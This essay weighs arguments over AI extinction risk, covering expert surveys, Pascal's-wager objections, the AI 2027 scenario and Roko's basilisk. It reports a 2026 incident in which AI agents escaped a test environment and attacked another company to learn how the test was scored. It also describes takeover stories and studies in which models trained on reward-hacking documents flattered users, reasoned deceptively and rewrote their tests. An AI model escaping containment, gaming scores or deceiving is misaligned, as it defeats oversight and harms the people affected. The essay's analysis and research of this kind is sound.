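*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several possible mechanisms, including poorly specified objectives, harmful human use, weak oversight and institutions that come to depend on AI. None requires the AI to be conscious or hostile. But the paper also distinguishes extinction from an AI's abilities, its influence and people's loss of control over it, and says that each mechanism needs a further argument for why the damage would be permanent.

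Many possible stories can still have a low total probability. Even if the stranger described a billion spells, the passer-by would give all of them together very little weight, because she knows of no mechanism that could make any of them work. To treat AI catastrophes the same way, she would need a reason to give the whole group a tiny weight.

### Why voting is not a mugging

A vote in a close state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If a voter thinks the better candidate would make each of 340 million people $100 better off, a total of $34 billion, then her vote has an expected value of $3,400, which easily justifies an hour in a queue.

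The voter's chance of changing the result is tiny because she shares the decision with millions of others. Ten million people who vote the same way have a good chance of changing the result, but if ten million people leave coins on the wall, the chance that they save anyone from the spell is still 1 in a trillion. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, an extra dollar raises the probability of success only very slightly, but he would call it Pascal's wager only if the effort as a whole had a tiny probability of success.

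Work on AI safety could have the same structure as voting. Suppose that spending $70 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That money would fund ten million grants of $7,000, each of which would lower the risk by 1 in a billion on average. With 8 billion people alive, each grant would save eight lives in expectation. Someone who ignores chances as small as 1 in a billion might refuse every grant and so give up the whole percentage point.

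This example depends mostly on the one percentage point. If there were only a 1 in a trillion chance that the $70 billion would achieve anything, donating it would be much like paying a mugger, however high the risk of extinction was. Similarly, a man who sells a $5 charm against AI catastrophe is a Pascal's mugger even if the probability of catastrophe is 10%.

The money could also do harm, for instance if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. If each grant had a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would fall from 8 lives to 1.6. Donors have ordinary evidence about which effect is more likely, such as the effects of earlier research, whereas the passer-by has almost no evidence about whether a coin would stop the spell or set it off.

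### What people estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Even 0.38% is 3.8 billion times the 1-in-a-trillion weight the passer-by gave the spell.

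The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparable had risen from 5% to 10%.

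More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same kinds of forecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a later wave, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The report gives separate estimates for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

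Two smaller surveys are even newer. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on the news site Cybernews's survey of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises answers that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* collected from 50 Nordic researchers and experts.

| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
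| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI this century | At least 10%, according to over four in ten | Alliancy |
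| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050 | 60–80% from three mathematicians, low from others, no estimate from a third group | Omni |

The 10% figure appears several times with different meanings. The AI Impacts question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the same median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. The LEAP question requires at least 800 million deaths but doesn't require extinction. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a 2026 panel of 272 experts counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. That threshold is much lower, so the panel's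 figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

Some current and former AI company staff give higher numbers. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak out. Irving also appears in a series of interviews with current and former lab staff, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the series' makers admit the sample isn't representative.

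The AI Impacts survey could have a similar problem, since only about a tenth of the researchers it invited responded. Katja Grace, who leads it, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. But correcting for selection alone couldn't bring the average anywhere near the probability we'd give to a spell working. The 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question gave a mean of 18.2%. If the rest of the 19,874 people invited had all answered zero, the mean would still have been about 1.4%.

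Agreement between sources can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer from 241 language models to the AI Impacts question was again 10%. It suggests that the models probably echo their training data, including published polls, so counting their answers as extra evidence could mean counting those polls twice.

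### The Pascal's wager charge

Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) is a reply to people who see an argument with an enormous payoff and conclude that it is another Pascal's wager. He thinks the wager's flaws are its tiny probability and the rival gods, not the size of its payoff. People who dismiss another argument because its payoff is large are assuming that it has the same two flaws without checking.

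His main example was cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He thought existing neuroscience gave it a reasonable chance of working, and that scenarios in which revival leads to something terrible were too far-fetched to offset it. A reader objected that supporters of cryonics often talk about a thousand extra years of life without giving a probability. A sceptic who then brings up Pascal may be asking for that probability. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who describes human extinction at length but says little about how likely it is.

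*Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a later forum post, argues that when the stakes are finite, a mugger succeeds only if his victim assigns a high enough probability to his claim, so the victim's mistake may be to overestimate that probability. If the passer-by gave the spell a probability of 1 in 2,000, she would value leaving the coin at $50 million. By Yudkowsky's definition this would no longer be a Pascal's wager, since 1 in 2,000 isn't tiny, but she would still be a victim. An estimate of 10% therefore doesn't answer the charge until someone explains where it came from.

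Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs a justified estimate before it restricts what people may do. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never driven humanity extinct, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with their personal judgement, and nobody can check how accurate it is for events this rare.

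Track records do little to show whose estimates of rare disasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 99% if the second is. Seeing no disasters therefore favours the second by less than 3 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

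Wording can also change people's answers enormously. In work connected with the 2022 tournament, the general public's median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042, but full automation of every occupation only by 2098.

One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to give a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $80 billion and would halve the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 in 500,000. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, accepts that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He still calls 10% within a decade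 a reasonable figure and concludes that we should be cautious (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the benefits of the measure are as uncertain as the risk. Restrictions might leave AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, and TVW reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers such concentration the biggest danger. Their 2024 essay favoured policies that would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued for making society more resilient, partly because people who disagree about the future can support that.

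*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project in which further debate among 22 participants did not bring their estimates much closer together. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They expected that settling one of their most important short-term disagreements would close the gap by only about one percentage point. They were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptical group.

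Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating 10% as a measurement. But the same lack of data and theory makes 1 in a trillion just as hard to justify. If an argument that AI can't cause a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and there is a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000. Allowing for error raised the probability of the stranger's spell only a little, because the extra probability was split among a billion alternatives. The risk of an AI catastrophe already includes all the ways it could happen, so it doesn't have to be split.

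### Is superintelligence magic?

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often sounds like magic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes almost godlike power to it, according to SMARTmania. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks predictions of extinction resemble religious arguments because nobody can prove or disprove them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* includes both her criticism and attempts to explain how an AI would cause extinction.

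Some abilities that people imagine an AI having really are like magic. An AI that sent messages faster than light would break the laws of physics as we know them, and no computer program could be a halting oracle like the one Wei Dai's aliens claimed to have. A scenario that depends on such an ability deserves about as much weight as one that depends on magic.

Designing a dangerous virus or finding a flaw in a company's software requires no magic. Viruses evolve without a designer, and human hackers find flaws every week. An AI would only need to do such things better, faster or in more places at once. The Cybernews survey shows why it matters to distinguish scenarios that need new technology from those that need different physics. As Alliancy reports, 69.6% of the researchers thought superintelligence would take a technological breakthrough. They doubted that present methods are enough,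 which is compatible with thinking that physics allows superintelligence.

Abilities that merely exceed human skill can quickly stop being speculative. In 2025 LEAP was still asking forecasters whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts from its AI work on 6 October 2026. The L.A. Times reports that AI has also helped scientists design new viruses.

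The clearest 2026 example of an AI event that would have sounded like fiction a few years earlier came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test was scored. All of this happened on ordinary computers and can be explained without revising physics.

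AI progress in software and mathematics is weaker evidence of what AI can do in biology, where it can't check its work in seconds. In a Scripps News article, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares building a pathogen to assembling Lego without instructions. He says the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and that drug design would be easy if designing molecules were enough. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers in the same article that an AI could trick a human into doing the lab work. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests it could use an automated laboratory.

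These replies deal with the AI's lack of hands, but the experiments could still fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an AI that made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But people might notice the failures and stop the AI. Similarly, some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act before an AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The claim that an AI "would find a way" resembles magic when it takes the place of every step in the plan. It is more reasonable when it covers one step that people already know how to do, such as persuading an employee to open an email. Someone who can't name the AI's method may argue that a beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. That argument is sound for chess because both players start with the same pieces and thousands of recorded games show what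 skill can do. But a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a much weaker player, and nobody knows how well an AI's intelligence would make up for its lack of laboratories, money or allies.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. Most of them would be dead by then, so it would have to torture simulated copies of them. The threat is supposed to work because people who foresee the punishment will help build the AI sooner. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years, which helped make the idea famous as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

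Simulating people may not break any law of physics, so the basilisk isn't necessarily magic in the strict sense, but it is a very specific story. Even if someone builds a superintelligence, it must want to have existed sooner, be able to reconstruct people who died long ago, and know which of them helped. It must also carry out threats about the past and choose to punish people who did nothing, and the suffering of a copy must matter to the original person. If superintelligence has a 50% chance and each of these six conditions has a 1 in 100 chance given the earlier ones, the basilisk has a probability of 1 in 2 trillion, half the weight of the spell. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a story can start from a likely event and still be as improbable as the stranger's.

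Hearing about Roko's basilisk isn't evidence that it will exist, since Roko knew nothing about future AIs that other people didn't. But unlike hearing about the spell, hearing about the basilisk does leave the listener worse off, because the AI in the story punishes only people who knew about it.

The basilisk also has obvious mirror hypotheses. A future AI might punish people who rushed to build it without making it safe, or people who give in to threats. As with Pascal's gods, nothing guarantees that these threats cancel exactly.

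A better reason to ignore this threat is that the AI has no clear incentive to carry it out. Once the AI exists, torturing anyone uses up resources and can't make its creation happen any earlier. It would gain from the threat only if people in the past had predicted the punishment and given in. It gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse regardless, so the updateless reasoning that favours paying Omega can also support refusing the basilisk. Someone who isn't an updateless reasoner can point out that by the time the AI could punish anyone, it would already have what the threat was meant to achieve.

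## Who chooses which AI scenarios are discussed, and what follows?

Yudkowsky's ban helped make Roko's basilisk famous, but it didn't make the scenario any more likely. Other AI scenarios have far more research behind them, but they are still a handful someone picked from an enormous number of possible futures. Whether steps 3 and 4 of the argument about magic hold for these scenarios depends on what their writers know and whether their stories can help cause the events they describe.

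### One storyline out of many

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known recent example. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors set out a timeline for OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. During 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and AI becomes far better than people at every mental task. Researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain does not slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and humans stay in control.

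The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending from the same starting point because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

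Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choices in a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI's goals would differ from ours, they tried to depict what they thought most likely. On the details, they forced themselves to pick something. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

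Picking the most likely event for each month wouldn't have worked. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any single month, nothing extraordinary would probably happen, but over three years there is about a 67% chance that something would. A story without surprises can therefore be a poor guide to the future, even though each surprise is improbable.

Kokotajlo told Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the chance of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". He still expected events to broadly resemble the scenario.

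The year in the title was only the authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and puts the other 45% on later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she is 80% sure AGI won't arrive that year, and the combined probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians, the dates by which each author thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. At publication, Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively.

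The race ending is also less certain than the story makes it seem. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it.

### What critics said about the choice

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the story a work of fiction that people take too seriously. He objects that the authors chose one vivid nightmare and gave no odds for the alternatives, and he compares its effect on readers to the Linda problem. He then supposes that the dark ending requires eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies:

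0.05<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

That is about 1 in 26 billion, which Marcus calls indistinguishable from zero. But he chose 5% as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice. At 50% each, the combined probability is 1 in 256, and at 80% each it is about 17%. Marcus also says that a late step would delay the whole timeline. This is a much stronger objection to the predicted dates than to the predicted danger, since a catastrophe would be just as real if it came ten years late.

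Others thought the authors had been too hopeful. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path in the story and says the slowdown ending relies on wildly optimistic miracles. Lifland, who partly agrees, told Filan that the authors had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the problem within two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic.

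In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects to the assumption, behind both of AI 2027's endings, that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. If defences improved along with the AI, a biological weapon might not kill everyone so easily.

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the researcher Saffron Huang argues that the story fixes readers' attention on one path through a very uncertain future, and that its authors then excuse this by saying the uncertainty is wide. In the story, a close committee vote decides humanity's fate, and readers learn little about what they could do to change it.

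The authors agree that one storyline is too few. Kokotajlo told Sun that he wanted a whole tree of scenarios, so nobody would mistake a single branch for a certainty. But a contest for alternatives drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. *AI 2027* had taken about five people more than half a year of full-time work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it several times to make it engaging. Much of its prominence therefore comes from the work and skill that went into telling it, and is weak evidence of how probable it is compared with futures that nobody has described so well.

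In one rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), nothing particularly scary happens by the end of 2027 and AI is still not meaningfully improving itself. That would be hard to turn into a dramatic story. The Centre for Future Generations, a European institute, wrote its own AI scenarios with feedback from people working on similar projects, including *AI 2027*, so any resemblance between its scenarios and that one is only weak evidence that both are right.

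### How the predictions turned out

Putting dates in a story lets people check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) compared the first part of AI 2027 with what had happened.

| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
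| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

He concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on track. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the average to 75%. The coding test was one of the worst misses. Scores started at 72% and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted.

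Later in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions, because the authors had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some about computing power. They also recorded a clear miss, since they saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, as it does in the story.

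Huang's interviewer in the Reboot conversation had predicted that the authors would excuse failed predictions by saying that the general trend still held. Grading by "pace" carries that risk because it treats a slower world as the same story at a lower speed, when it might be a different one. Still, the authors published their numbers in advance and reported several failures, which makes them easier to hold to account than people who never published numbers.

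Accurate predictions for 2025 are only weak evidence that the predictions for 2027 will be accurate too. The early chapters largely extend existing trends, and the authors warned that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Suppose someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly would have given the 2025 results a 60% chance, and someone who expects progress to level off later would have given them 50%. The results then favour the first person's view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

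Kokotajlo's record is a better reason to listen to him. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, he foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Some people who publish predictions will be right by luck, and we hear most about them. But Kokotajlo told Sun that very few people write such scenarios. If so, few people could have been right by luck, which makes luck a less likely explanation of his success. He also guessed that dozens of other people in the field could have done just as well.

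### Other futures to talk about

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of human extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which escapes the company's control and releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend on AI to find treatments, until it no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one of many possible paths and don't expect events to follow it. They are confident only about the ending, just as a beginner playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves.

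So a critic who finds a hole in the Sable story hasn't refuted the book's main claim, though a reader who finds the story gripping hasn't gained much reason to believe it either. At most, the story shows one route to extinction with no obviously impossible step. *AI 2027* made the opposite choice, on the view that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had simply said that a superintelligent AI would find a way to win.

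In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, because after a method is invented, companies must build useful products with it and other organisations must change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, partly because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to think more about accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power than about an AI that escapes human control.

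"Normal technology" covers a huge range of futures, so it is bound to be more probable than any one dated story about OpenBrain. A fair comparison would set it against every future in which AI quickly automates its own development. In a joint article published in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams agreed that AI would probably remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

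### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how easily people lose sight of such a condition. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised ethicists who debated the distant possibilities of nanotechnology, such as radically enhanced human bodies. They would begin a sentence with "if this technology becomes possible" and end it with a consequence that seemed to need attention now, which made a mere possibility start to look inevitable.

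In terms of probability, the mistake is to confuse P(B | A) with P(B). Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe by that route is

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02.

A reader who forgets the "if" will think the probability is 40% instead of 2%. A story makes this mistake easier, because nobody writes "if" before every event in a plot. For example, AI Futures Project complained that articles about *AI 2027* in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that its forecasters had been confident of a milestone in 2027, when they had only called 2027 the most likely year.

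Nordmann's second objection is that ethical concern is scarce, so ethicists who focus on remote possibilities give less attention to present problems. Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a problem can be less likely or further away and still be more important. She argued that we have to look at speculative cases before we can decide where concern should go, and that discussing them can help us work out what we value. In 2010 Armin Grunwald suggested treating much of this speculation as exploratory philosophy, which helps people understand an idea but doesn't guide what they should do about it.

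Roache's reply fits the argument about expected value better than Nordmann's objection does. A 2% chance of losing 8 billion lives is worth some attention now, especially if precautions take years to prepare. But Nordmann is right that the 2% needs its own defence, however convincing the account of what would follow.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Whether speculation uses up concern is partly an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three preregistered online survey experiments. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to Hoes, as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then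 said how worried they were about various risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People were already much more concerned about those harms than about extinction. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the claim that a frightening headline immediately makes people stop worrying about other things. It is weaker evidence about Nordmann's complaint, which was about how experts spend their working time. People can easily worry about two problems at once, but the time researchers spend and the money ministries spend on one problem can't also go to the other. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas the public has heard about AI catastrophe for years.

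People who campaign about AI have a different reason to choose their stories carefully. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that messages about harms closer to home, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raise concern. A story can therefore be a poor way to mobilise people even if it distracts nobody, and neither result is evidence about whether the story is true.

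### What the speakers know and what they gain

AI companies know things that outsiders don't, because they test their models before releasing them. They also have a stake in what people believe about AI. A writer for The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to focus on existential risk. The writer suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat is easier for them than dealing with the harms AI is already causing. Marcus adds that talk of imminent AGI helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise enormous sums.

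As with the stranger, we should ask how likely the companies would be to say this if it were false. Investors like to hear that AGI is close, so a company has a reason to say so whether or not it's true. Saying that the product might kill everyone is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it invites regulation and frightens customers. The warning is therefore probably better evidence than the claim that AGI is close, though a cynic could say it also makes the product sound powerful.

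Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by someone who works on AI safety, predicts that this will clearly have been proved wrong by the middle of that year. It still predicts that AI will make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast. So safety researchers don't simply repeat what the companies say, though they have biases of their own.

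In 2021, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060, and he generally assumed that people who went into AI safety were more inclined than others to expect it soon. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He has forgotten exactly why he changed it, but thinks one reason was that he spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. His colleagues may have had good arguments, but if he partly absorbed their view, his estimate and theirs should not count as two independent opinions.

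People who choose which scenarios get discussed can also have a financial interest in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* names Jonas Vollmer as a member of the group and mentions that his investment firm invested early in Anthropic. That gives the firm a reason to want AI companies to succeed, although a story in which the leading company's product wipes out humanity seems unlikely to help them.

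Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Marcus has criticised the claims of AI companies for years, and rapid progress would embarrass him. In the Reboot conversation, Huang's interviewer recalled critics who pointed out every new model's mistakes, even as the models clearly improved.

None of these motives shows that anyone is wrong. A detective who accuses a personal enemy may still have found the murderer. But the motives are a reason to give less weight to the fact that someone raised a scenario and more to evidence that other people can check.

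### When talking changes the probability

Suppose someone invents a rumour that a bank is about to fail. The rumour is no evidence that the bank is in trouble, but if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, the bank may fail. Step 4 of the argument is only that a speaker's choice of scenario is normally no evidence that it is real. It doesn't rule out that talking about a scenario could help to cause it.

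Marcus thinks *AI 2027* works like the rumour, in that a story about an arms race between the United States and China encourages hawks in both countries to put more money into AI. Huang recalled in the Reboot conversation that Kokotajlo had told her the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. A warning can also make an outcome less likely by persuading people to take precautions. Nobody has measured which effect of *AI 2027* is larger.

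The scenarios people discuss may also affect AI systems themselves. Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI systems that lie, escape or take over. In a 2025 essay, the researcher Alex Turner warned that such text might teach models to behave the same way. *AI 2027* mentions in passing that ideas from science fiction seem to show up in AI behaviour.

Researchers have begun to test this. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), a team at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Some documents said that Anthropic's model Claude often cheats and others that it never does, but none showed it cheating. Models trained on the first kind became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally rewrote the tests meant to check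 their code. Further training, similar to what companies give their products, removed the worst of this behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, describes a larger test. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and varied how much of the training text was about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

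These experiments support the hypothesis that what people write about AI can change how it behaves, but they don't show that stories could make an AI take over the world. The models in the 2026 study were much smaller than the leading ones, and choosing a bad answer in a test is very different from carrying out a plan. The researchers also added documents in bulk, so we can't tell from the results what effect a single text such as *AI 2027* would have among trillions of words.

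When Sun raised the worry, Kokotajlo answered that if a company's AI would take over because it had read a scary story, the company has already built it badly. He compared such an AI to a Moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should take the raccoons out, but the astronauts still shouldn't get in. This is a sensible warning to the company, but it doesn't show that the stories do no harm. If companies are going to deploy badly built AIs anyway, the stories could still make a takeover more likely.

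Even a tiny effect on the risk of extinction could matter. With 8 billion people alive, a text that raised the risk by 1 in a million would kill 8,000 people on average. If it also persuaded people to take precautions that lowered the risk by 2 in a million, it would save 8,000 lives overall. Both risk figures are invented, but researchers can train models with and without such texts to investigate the first effect. The stranger's spell, by contrast, is no more likely to work if he tells a billion people about it than if he tells one.
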